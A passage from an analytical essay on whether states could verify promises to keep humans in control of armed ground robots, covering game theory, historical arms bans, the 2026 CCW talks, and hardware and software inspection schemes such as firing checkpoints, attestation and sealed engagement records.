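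The conflict is severe for armed robots, whose code would be as useful to an enemy as to an inspector.

### Two states and a secret mode

An example shows how much depends on the chance of detection. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to give up autonomous targeting or secretly keep it as a dormant mode. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that state.

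| | B gives it up | B secretly keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives it up** | A 4, B 4 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A secretly keeps it** | A 5, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Each state would rather they both gave up the mode, which is worth 4 to each, than both kept it, which is worth 2 to each. Each does worst if it alone gives up the mode.

If cheating is undetectable, each state does better by keeping the mode, whatever the other does. If B gives it up, A gets 5 by keeping it and 4 by giving it up. If B keeps it, A gets 2 by keeping it and 0 by giving it up. The same is true for B, so both keep the mode and get 2 instead of the 4 they would get if both gave it up. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a state that intended to cheat would make the same promise.

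Now let *d* be the probability that a state detects its rival's cheating in time. It then installs the mode too, and both get 2. A state that cheats on an honest rival can expect

*5(1 − d) + 2d = 5 − 3d*

Honesty is worth 4, so when *d* is greater than one third, a state does worse by cheating on an honest rival than by being honest. Inspections can meet this threshold without being perfect.

They do not remove the need for trust, though. If A is certain that B is cheating, A should still keep the mode, since giving it up earns A only *2d*. Let *p* be A's confidence that B is honest. If *d* is 0.5, giving up the mode is worth *4p + (1 − p)* to A and keeping it is worth *3.5p + 2(1 − p)*, so A should give it up if *p* is above two thirds. If *d* rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to about 22 per cent. If *d* is zero, A should keep the mode however confident it is, because it would do best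 by exploiting an honest rival.

Coe and Vaynman's problem appears when inspections expose weaknesses, lowering each state's payoff by *c*. Mutual restraint is then worth *4 − c*, and if *c* is more than 2, both states prefer no agreement. A deal requires inspections intrusive enough to push *d* above one third but discreet enough to keep *c* below 2, and such inspections may not exist.

The gain from cheating matters as much as the chance of detection. If a lone cheater gained 3 instead of 5, honesty would be the best response to an honest rival even if cheating could never be detected. Each state would then need to be only two-thirds confident that the other was honest. The Commission described its nuclear pledge as a response to a prisoner's dilemma, but its reasoning better fits this case, where cheating gains less. An unverified promise can work if the forbidden weapon adds little to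 what an army already has, or if its owner also fears it.

### Bans that armies keep without inspectors

Some bans have lasted for generations on roughly those terms. At the 1899 Hague peace conference, governments renounced bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, causing larger wounds. The declaration has no inspectors, and as CNAS points out, police forces and private owners use such bullets regularly, so armies could easily get them. Many states still forgo them in war. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, again without formal verification. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this ban's success partly to its narrow scope, because armies may still use lasers that temporarily dazzle enemy soldiers, which have a similar effect in battle.

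Armies give up little under the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, since an ordinary bullet also puts a soldier out of action. Violations would tend to leave physical evidence, because surgeons can recognise the wounds from expanding bullets and an army would notice if its soldiers were going blind. But a wound from a robot's rifle does not show whether an operator pressed fire.

Poison gas is a better test because it has real military value. Even the threat of it makes soldiers wear masks, which make it harder to breathe, see and shoot. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use without any means of verification, and most armies have obeyed. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. Nazi Germany did not use gas against armies that could retaliate, but it murdered prisoners with it on a vast scale. Bashar al-Assad's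 government in Syria later used gas against people who had no means of retaliating.

The 1925 protocol left stockpiles legal, so rivals could assume that each other's armies kept gas shells. A similar pledge for ground robots would let every army keep an autonomous mode if it promised not to be the first to switch it on. Governments would not have to trust that their rivals had no secret patch. This is probably the most defensible way to rely on promises, because it drops the claims that are hardest to check and keeps only the promise about use.

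But retaliation requires knowing that the other side broke the rule. A gas attack is hard to mistake for something else, but if a ground robot kills three soldiers in a trench, their army may be unable to tell whether a person ordered the shots. It could miss a real violation, or switch its own robots to autonomous mode in response to one that never happened.

### Where promises failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows that a state may break a ban on a weapon that seems valuable and is easy to hide. The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another can only take the matter to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union joined and then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, far more than an autonomy patch would need. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at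 least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned much of the programme's scale only when one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

Between the world wars, governments agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship until the ship's passengers and crew were safe. A submarine that surfaced to obey this rule became an easy target, and navies abandoned the rule in the Second World War. Scharre and Lamberth found that total bans have generally worked better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Requiring a human order for each shot is a rule of the second kind. An army can obey it easily while its radio links work, but once jamming cuts them, its robots must either stop fighting or break the rule.

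Scharre and Lamberth consider military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict a weapon. The military value of autonomous targeting on the ground is still uncertain. A mode that often mistakes a farmer for a soldier, or one side's soldiers for the other's, would be less useful than its promoters hope. But if autonomous targeting works even moderately well, it would let robots fight through jamming and let one operator run several of them. Its military value would then be closer to the submarine's than to the blinding laser's, and the long survival of the laser ban would be weak evidence that states would keep an unverified promise about robots.

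### How common unverified agreements are

These cases are not rare exceptions. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 in a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. They sorted the agreements into four levels of oversight:

- Verified compliance: an independent body has the right to check what states report.
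- Demonstrated compliance: states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation: states can raise concerns, but no binding procedure follows.
- No oversight of any kind.

The last group was the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent of the total. Wan and colleagues also found that agreements with independent verification were concentrated in the 1990s, which produced 17 of them, while the following decade produced none. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

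The study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and Uppsala published it as a blog post. The post does not list how each agreement was classified, and some classifications look loose. It includes the US–Soviet SALT agreements of the 1970s in the "infrastructure of independent inspection", but CNAS notes that each side monitored the other by its own means, such as satellites. The count also gives a minor regional accord the same weight as a global treaty.

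The 40 per cent figure measures how often governments sign agreements without oversight, not how often they keep them. Wan and colleagues call such agreements fragile, but the treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 despite strong verification, while the ban on expanding bullets has lasted for more than a century without it. The figure does show that governments can reach agreements without verification.

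### What else could support a promise

Reputation gives a state some reason to keep its word, since other states may trust its next promise less if they catch it lying. Wan and colleagues argue that after the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, using these weapons harmed a country's reputation in a way it had not before. Russia and Ukraine, which never joined the treaty, have both used them and evidently accepted that harm. A dormant mode would also damage its owner's reputation only after someone discovered it, perhaps during a war that mattered more to the owner than its reputation.

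Domestic law can make a promise harder to break in secret. If a parliament made it a crime to install autonomous targeting software, programmers would have a legal ground for refusing and perhaps some protection if they reported it. Directive 3000.09 does not make it a crime, and a government can replace such a directive without asking its legislature. Such a law would reassure foreign governments only if they believed that the country's courts and press were free to expose a violation. That belief is more reasonable for some countries than for others, so domestic law is an uneven basis for an agreement between rivals.

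Many states must also review new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, but need not publish the result. The United States has not joined that treaty but conducts reviews under its own policy. The Commission was satisfied with those reviews and found "little evidence" of equally rigorous procedures among America's competitors. Those competitors could reply that the Pentagon has declined to say which weapons went through its own review. In any case, a review assesses whether a weapon is lawful, and a robot with an autonomous mode might well pass.

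Governments can also exchange information without inspections, through what diplomats call *confidence-building measures*. One example is the Helsinki agreement of 1975, under which European states, the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada gave notice of large military exercises so that nobody would mistake one for an invasion. Michael Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021 that governments agree on how autonomous vehicles should behave near one another's forces, on the model of a 1972 US–Soviet agreement about encounters at sea.

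Measures like these can prevent accidents and work best when both sides want to avoid the same thing, but they are much less useful against deliberate concealment. An army could explain its rules on human control, let foreign officers watch its operators train, and truthfully answer every question about its current software while keeping the autonomy patch on a server elsewhere.

### What the experts' text asks of states

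The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty to which governments added the laser ban. The treaty has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Kerstin Vignard, who had been involved in the UN discussions since 2014, told CNAS (2021) that the prospects for hard rules, and for arms control generally, were slim. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts nevertheless worked out "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS.

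The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an advanced draft, provides for no inspections, no declarations of weapons or software, and no treaty body. The closest it comes to transparency is to encourage states to share their legal review practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations" and commercial secrecy. It also requires each state to have internal mechanisms for investigating its own possible violations of the laws of war.

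Under another clause in that draft, states should review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. A withheld patch that enabled autonomous targeting would be an obvious candidate for review, although a lawyer could object that the clause covers only changes to weapons that are already autonomous.

A version from July 2026 also required *traceability*, which would help investigators reconstruct how a weapon came to attack something. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep this requirement, along with the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable and explainable.

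The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after several delegations had weakened it. *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, includes delegations' reactions. Brazil and Cuba regretted the removal of traceability. France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications. The clause on reviewing modifications, which is the most relevant to a withheld patch, was therefore still unsettled.

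In the same transcript, the interpreted French statement lists "verification measures" among the report's contents. The chair did not mention any when he summarised the report, nor did the other delegations that listed its contents. The phrase may be an interpreter's mistake or refer to states' checks on their own weapons.

The experts did take a helpful step on dormant modes. Before the adoption, the chair explained that their description of LAWS does not depend on a weapon's purpose or primary function. "What matters is what a system is capable of doing," he said, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. On this reading, a robot with an installed autonomous mode would count as a LAWS even if its crew always fired it remotely. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, looks at how officials intend a weapon to function. A robot whose patch was still on a server would probably not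 count until someone installed it. Counting as a LAWS does not make a weapon illegal, and the text gives outsiders no way to find out what a robot can do. At the same meeting, Turkey said for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

### The November conference

The report then went to the CCW's review conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Supporters of a treaty had reason to hope that the conference would mandate negotiations. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Shortly before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition called for a year of negotiations leading to a binding protocol. In October 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution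 that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Turkish news site Anews.

Russia had said in September that human control is important but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods" for themselves, and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States wanted more expert work on how existing law applies. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they carry out their legal obligations, as a "confidence building and transparency measure". India likewise wanted states to use the group to compare national practices.

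The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November, after negotiations through the night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed. A majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

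Anews reports that the experts will continue their work in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, who favours a treaty, writes that the United States and Russia both gradually weakened the text. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster RTS that both countries opposed a binding agreement. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said that the American delegates had looked for a compromise. These accounts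 can both be true, because a delegation can work hard for a consensus that commits it to very little.

The public argument in Geneva was about whether the rules should be legally binding, and much less about how anyone would check compliance. The Red Cross wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Its August list of essential additions to the text does not include inspections, and the campaign groups' call before the conference does not mention them. Both may reasonably think that a ban has to come before a way of checking it, and that a binding treaty would push more governments to write the rules into domestic law. But the treaty they describe would rely on each state's word about the software in its robots. Until the new mandate produces something, there is no CCW protocol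 on autonomous weapons for a government to break by keeping an autonomy patch in reserve.

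## The view that software and hardware can be inspected

The experts' text in Geneva relies on each state's word, but some researchers think inspectors could check a promise of human control without reading all of a robot's software. Mittelsteadt accepted that armies would resist a full reading, and in 2021 he worked out one of the more detailed proposals. He focuses mainly on what any artificial intelligence in a weapon could command, and much less on whether the weapon has any.

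He took his standard of success from Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States. Nitze held that verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By that standard, a method may be worth having even if a determined cheat could sometimes defeat it.

### Inspecting only the part that fires

Mittelsteadt's scheme for a weapon that must keep a human in the loop has four steps:

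1. The states agree which function a human must control. Here it is firing.
2. They divide the weapon's subsystems into a *verification zone*, which inspectors may examine, and *quarantine zones*, which stay closed. Inspectors assume that every closed part contains AI.
3. Inspectors examine the open part and trace every instruction that enters it back to its source.
4. If an instruction to fire can come from a closed part, inspectors cannot rule out that AI controls the weapon. If it can come only from a human, through parts that the inspectors have examined, the weapon passes.

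The operating system, which coordinates everything else, stays closed because states would be least willing to show it. Mittelsteadt compares this to an iPhone, whose maker would much sooner let an inspector read the flashlight app's code than the whole phone's. A state could still hide a targeting program in the closed parts, but the program could not operate the trigger.

To enforce this separation, Mittelsteadt proposes a *checkpoint*, a small program that every instruction to the firing subsystem must pass through. It allows instructions from authorised sources and blocks the rest. A checkpoint can be short enough for an inspector to understand completely. It can also allow some instructions from a source and block others. What he calls a "centaur checkpoint" might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but not the instruction to fire.

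Few existing weapons have such a layout, and he expects states would have to introduce it gradually as they build new ones. Sending every instruction through one point could also slow the weapon down, and opening part of the code could help hackers.

### The scheme on one armed robot

Ukrainian robots already have some of the separation that the scheme needs. Levytska (2026) reports in *Ukrainian-made Buria turret with 2 km engagement range* that Frontline Robotics makes a grenade launcher turret called Buria, while a different company, Burevii, makes the Ardal vehicle that carries it. The vehicle's driving software could therefore stay closed. Opening the turret's software would be harder, because it calculates trajectories and may help to find targets, and the maker would want to keep both functions secret. The open part would have to be smaller than the turret. It could be a *firing controller*,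 a separate small processor that only sends current to the actuator that pulls the trigger.

The operator's order still reaches this controller through the radio and the onboard computer, which are both closed. The controller therefore needs a way to distinguish a real order from one that the onboard computer has made up. Mittelsteadt mentions authentication without going into detail, but a standard method would be a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone with a matching public key can check. A shot could then go as follows:

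1. The firing controller generates a random number and sends it to the operator's console.
2. The operator presses fire. The console signs a message that contains the random number and the robot's serial number.
3. The onboard computer passes the signed message to the firing controller.
4. The controller checks the signature and checks that it issued that random number within the last two seconds. It then allows one burst and discards the number.

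The onboard computer can block an order but cannot forge one. It cannot reuse yesterday's order either, because the random number would be wrong.

This is an improvement on reading millions of lines of code, but it leaves several ways to cheat. The army creates the keys, so it could put a copy of the console's secret key in the onboard computer, and the robot could then sign its own orders. To prevent this, the console would need a sealed chip that generates the key and never releases it. Inspectors would have to watch each console being paired with its robot, including whenever a unit replaced a broken console.

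Autonomous targeting software could also run at the operator's end, where the video already arrives. It could pick a target and send a properly signed order with no operator present. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the console too, at least the path from the fire button to the chip that signs orders.

Even a genuine order to fire does not show who chose the target. The onboard computer turns the gun and could move it from the figure the operator saw to another just before the shot. A centaur checkpoint permits this by design because it lets AI aim.

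Finally, the states would have to agree on what counts as one order. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* (2026), Makar, who commands the NC13 robot company, says that AI in the combat modules follows moving objects and alerts the operator. The article adds that a human controls the firing. But Makar also describes a grenade launcher turret that lets operators mark the edges of a wood. If infantry is moving there, he says, "the turret will independently engage targets across that zone in a zigzag pattern". He may mean that an operator sees the infantry and starts a prepared pattern of fire, or that the turret detects the infantry and starts firing by itself. A checkpoint might allow both if it accepted a single order for the whole wood, but it would allow neither if it required a new order for each burst.

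### A physical break in the firing circuit

Mittelsteadt also mentions the *air gap*, a cruder kind of separation in which nothing connects the weapon to a computer, so the computer cannot fire it. He does not design one for a remotely operated gun, but many machines contain a similar device called an interlock. For example, opening a microwave oven's door cuts power to the part that makes the microwaves, whatever the oven's control chip is doing.

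On an armed robot, the interlock could be a relay (an electrically operated switch) in the wire that feeds the actuator. The relay would stay open until a separate receiver picked up the operator's signal. The onboard computer would have no connection to the relay or the receiver, so no update to that computer could close the circuit. Inspectors could check this by tracing the wires, without learning anything about the targeting software.

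The interlock needs some software because no cable connects the operator's button to the relay. Frontline's operators may be 20 to 50 kilometres away, according to the news site News Anyway, so their orders have to travel by radio or satellite, and the robot has to decode them. With a Starlink terminal, the orders arrive mixed with other internet data, so a wholly separate receiver is impractical. The physical break would probably be a checkpoint on its own chip, with a program that nobody can rewrite and a relay behind it. This would still be much better than a checkpoint that shares the onboard computer, where an update could replace it.

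The relay must also open again after every burst. If it stayed closed while the operator held the button down, a soldier could tape it down and let the onboard computer decide when to fire.

A mechanic could bypass the relay with a wire. According to Ukrainska Pravda, the only mechanical change engineers make to the machine gun is an electric trigger, and brackets let crews swap weapons quickly. Ukrainian troops modify most of the ground robots they use, so plenty of them have the skills. If the job took an hour per robot, 100 mechanics could convert 5,000 robots in 50 hours each, or a little over a week, while a software update could reach the same robots in minutes.

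By Nitze's standard, a week is better than minutes but still gives other states little time to respond. The greater benefit may be that a hundred mechanics would know about the change, and any of them might reveal it. Inspectors could gain more time if the makers sealed the relay, receiver and actuator in a single block that would show if it had been opened. The army would then have to build thousands of replacement blocks in secret.

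### Looking for AI chips

States that refuse to show any code might still let inspectors examine the hardware, since that reveals fewer secrets. Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors look for AI chips, which are built to do many low-precision multiplications at once, because these make up most of the arithmetic in neural networks. If the firing subsystem has no such chip and no connection to one, AI probably does not control it.

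He calls this a blunt method for a first pass and concedes that ordinary processors can also run AI, usually more slowly. That concession matters a great deal for armed robots. In 2019 Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google described neural networks that detect whether a picture contains a person and fit into about 250 kilobytes of memory, which even very cheap chips have. These networks make many mistakes, but they might be good enough for a stationary gun covering an empty road if its owner tolerated those mistakes.

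Finding an AI chip proves just as little, because remotely operated robots use such chips to help the operator, and others use them to move. *Ground robots leveraging AI to function as a team* (McHale, 2026) describes a four-legged robot from the company Shifters that contains parts from the chip maker NVIDIA and uses AI to carry out a commander's instructions and coordinate with other robots. The company already advertises the AI hardware, so an inspector who opened the robot and found it would learn nothing new.

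The wires connected to the firing controller are better evidence than the chips inside it. If no video reaches the controller, it cannot recognise a target, however powerful its processor is. It could still pass on a command from another computer that receives video, so inspectors would need to account for every connection, including any hidden radio.

### Comparing the code with an approved copy

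These inspections show only the robot's state on the day of the visit. To detect later changes, Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors hash the code they have approved, keep the hash, and compare it with a new hash on the next visit. He also imagines a device on the robot that would hash the code from time to time and broadcast the result.

A matching hash shows only that the measured code has not changed, so its value depends on what the inspectors measure. A robot's camera, radio and motors may each have small processors that run their own programs. The settings file is a particular problem because a longer time limit on an operator's approval could amount to an autonomous mode. A hash that leaves out the file will not reveal such a change, but one that includes it will change whenever the crew enters a new radio frequency. Inspectors could hash the dangerous settings separately, but they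 would first have to identify which settings are dangerous.

If the onboard computer hashes its own memory, altered software can return the approved hash. Inspectors would therefore have to read the memory with their own equipment or rely on a part of the robot that the army cannot alter.

Mittelsteadt also considers *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program so that it works as before but people cannot understand it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the robot's code later. He considers this less secure than hashing, partly because DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, estimated that undoing the best existing methods took about a day. Inspectors also cannot tell whether a scrambled program obeys the rules, so the comparison shows only that the program is unchanged, which a hash would also show. An enemy who got hold of the copy could run it to learn which camouflage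 defeats it.

### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

Arms inspectors have sometimes measured a weapon from outside when they could not look inside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the similar-looking SS-25, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons outside the missile's canister, because the SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one.

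Mittelsteadt proposes a similar measurement for software. A running processor gives off weak electromagnetic waves, known as Van Eck radiation, which vary with the instructions it carries out. Engineers would attach a sensor to the robot and record the patterns the approved software produces. The sensor would later report any other pattern. The signals are too garbled to reveal how the software works, so the army would risk exposing few secrets.

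Mittelsteadt cites DARPA-funded research from 2019 that detected malicious code in this way more than 99 per cent of the time. But the researchers used simple devices, such as a syringe pump and a small robotic arm, whose processors repeat the same short tasks. An armed robot's onboard computer does many things at once. He adds that ageing chips, power lines and jamming equipment would change the readings, and jamming is common on battlefields.

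A dormant mode could go undetected by even a perfect sensor. If the mode was already installed when the engineers made their recording, its code is part of the approved software. The program that detects people runs whether the mode is on or off, because it also helps the operator. Switching the mode on may change the result of just one comparison among the billions of instructions the computer carries out each second. A sensor would be more likely to detect a patch that added a new neural network, but only after the army had installed it.

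### Secure start-up and remote attestation

With *secure boot*, a chip always starts with a small program that the factory stored in it permanently. This program checks the signature on the next program before running it, and each later program does the same. If a signature is wrong, the chip stops. This protects well against hackers, but it shows only that whoever holds the signing key approved the software. A defence ministry that holds the key can sign an autonomous targeting mode as easily as a bug fix.

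*Remote attestation* gives an outsider a report on which software has started. A security chip in the robot keeps a number *R*, which begins at zero. Just before a program *p* runs, the chip replaces *R* with a new value:

*new R = H(old R, H(p))*

*H* is the hash function. Because each value depends on the one before it, the final *R* will differ if anyone has changed even one program or the order in which the programs start. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip uses a key that never leaves it to sign both *R* and the random number. The random number lets the inspector tell that the report is new. The inspector then compares *R* with the value for the approved software.

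This solves the problem of a computer reporting a false hash of its software, if the security chip is sound. It does not reveal what the computer loads after startup, unless the approved software blocks or reports such loading. It also does not reveal a second computer wired separately to the actuator.

An army could keep a compliant computer in a warehouse to pass inspections while a different one fired the gun. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) covers chips that securely report their location, which would expose this trick, but no army at war would reveal where its robots are. It would be better to put the security chip inside the sealed firing controller, so that the same part responds to the inspectors' checks and fires the gun.

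### What engineers have demonstrated

Secure boot and attestation are in wide commercial use, but most recent work on using them in international agreements concerns data centres that train and run large AI models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and describes six largely independent ways to check such agreements. Three rely on hardware and three on people, such as whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the hardware checks until research has advanced substantially, and they acknowledge that many of the technologies have yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

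In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and found that those most needed for checking compliance with treaties were the least mature. One of these is a meter on the chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years to deploy it widely.

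Some of this work would not help with robots even if it succeeded. Baker and colleagues consider computing that runs on thousands of chips for months, which a meter could reveal, but a targeting program might need only one small chip.

The proposal that comes closest to covering armed robots is the *guarantee processor* in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025). This security chip would sit beside an AI chip and produce claims about the AI chip's behaviour that outsiders could verify. One possible use the paper mentions is for a state to prove that its drones are configured to require a human in the loop.

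Rivals would first have to trust the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could design the chip together, or that each bloc could supply its own chip and the device would lock if the two produced different results. Such a lock might be acceptable in a data centre, but in a weapon it would mean that an army's guns stopped working whenever the enemy's chip produced a different result from its own.

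Aarne and Petrie would also have inspectors take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a state has tampered with *n* devices and inspectors examine each device with probability *p*, the chance that they examine at least one of the altered devices is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the state has altered 1,000 devices and inspectors sample one device in 1,000, the chance of finding at least one altered device is 63 per cent. If the state altered only 50, the chance would be about 5 per cent, and inspectors would have to examine roughly 4.5 per cent of all devices to raise it to 90 per cent. Sampling is much better at finding a change across a whole fleet than in a few special units. This fits Nitze's standard reasonably well, because 50 robots are unlikely to decide a war. But if the state is withholding a patch to install later, there are no altered devices to find on the day of the inspection.

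Ansari argues that such hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals on nuclear material and check whether anyone has broken them. Seals work well in a quiet storeroom, but many would break on a robot that drives over rubble under fire, even if nobody tampered with them.

No one appears to have proved to a foreign inspector, in a public demonstration, what software an armed robot was running. The nearest military work protects an army's own robots from hackers. Mott, Mikulski and Pereira (2022), in *Secure Software Updates for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, announced a secure way to update US military robots. Pereira, Mott and Mikulski (2023), in *Secure Update Process for Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, reported that they had built the system on a framework from the car industry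 and would test it against attacks on a robotic MRZR, a light off-road vehicle. Such a system can keep out an intruder's software, but it would accept a patch that the army itself had signed.

### Twenty changes a month

The Ukrainian maker DevDroid updates its combat robots' software remotely, much as phone companies do, according to RBC-Ukraine's *NATO impressed by Ukrainian combat robots, praise their key battlefield edge* (2026). According to Charter 97's *Ukrainian Combat Robots Got A Unique Chip That Amazed NATO* (2026), the company's research director says it can fix programming errors within minutes during combat. A treaty could require the treaty body to add a second signature to every update, which would be simple to engineer. But an army whose robots had just stopped responding would have to wait for foreign officials to approve the repair.

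Recording a hash of each version without a right of veto would be less intrusive, but it could still be a great deal of work. Mykyta Rozhkov of Frontline Robotics told Business Insider that the company adjusts its products as often as 20 times a month and brings out a major update twice a year, according to News Anyway. Suppose that ten makers did the same, that each had one product, and that every change produced new software. In a year, inspectors would need

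*10 × (20 × 12 + 2) = 2,420 approved hashes*

That is about ten versions every working day, and someone would have to examine each one before approving it. If each maker needed separate versions for three kinds of vehicle, the total would be 7,260. Ten makers is a plausible number. Ukrainska Pravda reported that 13 took part in a live-fire test that a Ukrainian brigade helped to run, although only five passed.

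The real number would probably be much lower. Rozhkov gave 20 as a maximum and did not say how many of the changes were to software. Maksym Vasylchenko, the director of Tencore, another maker, told the technology site Mezha that his company had begun to release 30 to 35 changes together as one update, and that these include changes to materials and design as well as software. If each of the ten makers bundled its 240 small changes a year in this way, it would release seven or eight updates, and inspectors would need 70 to 80 hashes in total.

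Mittelsteadt's narrow scope would reduce the work further. If inspectors hashed only the firing controller's code, and that code changed only with the major updates, they would need 20 hashes a year for ten makers. The makers could change everything else without telling anyone.

If inspectors hashed all the software instead, most mismatches would have innocent causes. A robot with a poor connection might miss an update, a mechanic might fit a spare computer with last month's software, or a unit might fix a fault itself. Suppose that inspectors check 10,000 robots, that 2,000 have unapproved software for such reasons, and that the army has secretly altered ten others. The inspectors would find 2,010 mismatches, 99.5 per cent of them innocent. They could not investigate each one thoroughly, and the army could explain the ten altered robots in the same way as the rest. An army that withheld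 its patch would have nothing to explain, because its robots would match the approved hashes until it installed the patch.

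## The view that every attack can be checked from sealed records

If an army installs a withheld patch and uses it, its robots will fire shots that nobody ordered. Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists and members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, focused their 2013 proposal on those shots. They thought nobody could prove that a weapon has no autonomous option, so they asked armies to prove after the fact that a person had ordered each attack, using engagement records that the armies keep but cannot secretly change.

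Checking attacks from sealed records requires a rule about events, which an army can record. A ban on autonomous weapons instead forbids a kind of object, which inspectors would have to recognise. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would keep the ban but check it through a second rule, that an accountable person must decide on each use of force. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024. He would have preferred a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, which would be easier to check, but he thinks too many countries already own armed drones.

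Under this scheme, it doesn't matter whether the targeting software was in the robot all along or arrived by radio a minute before the attack, which is an advantage over inspecting vehicles. But the scheme gives no warning before the first violation.

### What the console and the robot record

The operator's console would store the video and other data the operator saw, the commands it received and sent, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. A separate camera would film the operator's hands on the controls, with the screen in view. The 2013 paper suggests putting the identity codes in physical keys that the two people must guard and that the weapon needs in order to work. The record would run from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the order to fire. The robot would store its own data from the attack, including when the gun fired.

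The army keeps all of these records. The console and the robot each have a *glass box* attached, a tamper-resistant recorder whose hardware and software are public, so that the army and the treaty body both know what it does. For each attack, the console's glass box stores a hash of the console's record and the time of the order to fire. Together these form the *console code*, which Gubrud and Altmann call a "use of force identifier". The robot's glass box stores the time of the shot and a hash of the robot's data. It could detect the shot by itself, for example from the recoil, because an onboard computer with altered software might not report it.

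Immediately after the attack, the console sends its code over the ordinary link to the robot's glass box. This shows that the robot was in contact with that console. The order must also be timestamped before the shot, since a later order could not have caused it.

Inspectors from the treaty body visit periodically to check the glass boxes and copy the codes. Altmann would also let an army collect the codes on a national server, from which the treaty body would download them. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the treaty body's database would get only gibberish. This is a little too optimistic, because the times in it would show when an army's robots attack and how often.

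Some months later, the treaty body chooses some attacks, at random or because something looked suspicious, and asks the army for the original records. It checks these against the codes it already holds. Altmann expects the delay would rarely be much longer than a year.

### One burst of machine-gun fire

Suppose a robot with a machine gun is covering a road on the morning of 3 March. The times below are invented.

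| Time | Event | Where the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| 06:14:05.00 | The thermal camera shows a figure beside a ditch | Console record |
| 06:14:21.30 | The operator puts the aiming mark on the figure | Console record |
| 06:14:27.80 | The operator presses fire | Console record; time in the console's glass box |
| 06:14:28.05 | The gun fires its first shot | Robot's data; time in the robot's glass box |
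| 06:14:31.00 | The console closes its record and calculates the hash | Console's glass box |
| 06:14:31.20 | The console code reaches the robot | Robot's glass box |

Inspectors copy the codes on 20 March, and the treaty body requests the records in November. Both hashes match. The robot's glass box and the console's hold the same console code, and the order came a quarter of a second before the shot, a plausible delay for a radio link. An analyst then watches the video and sees the operator mark the figure and press fire.

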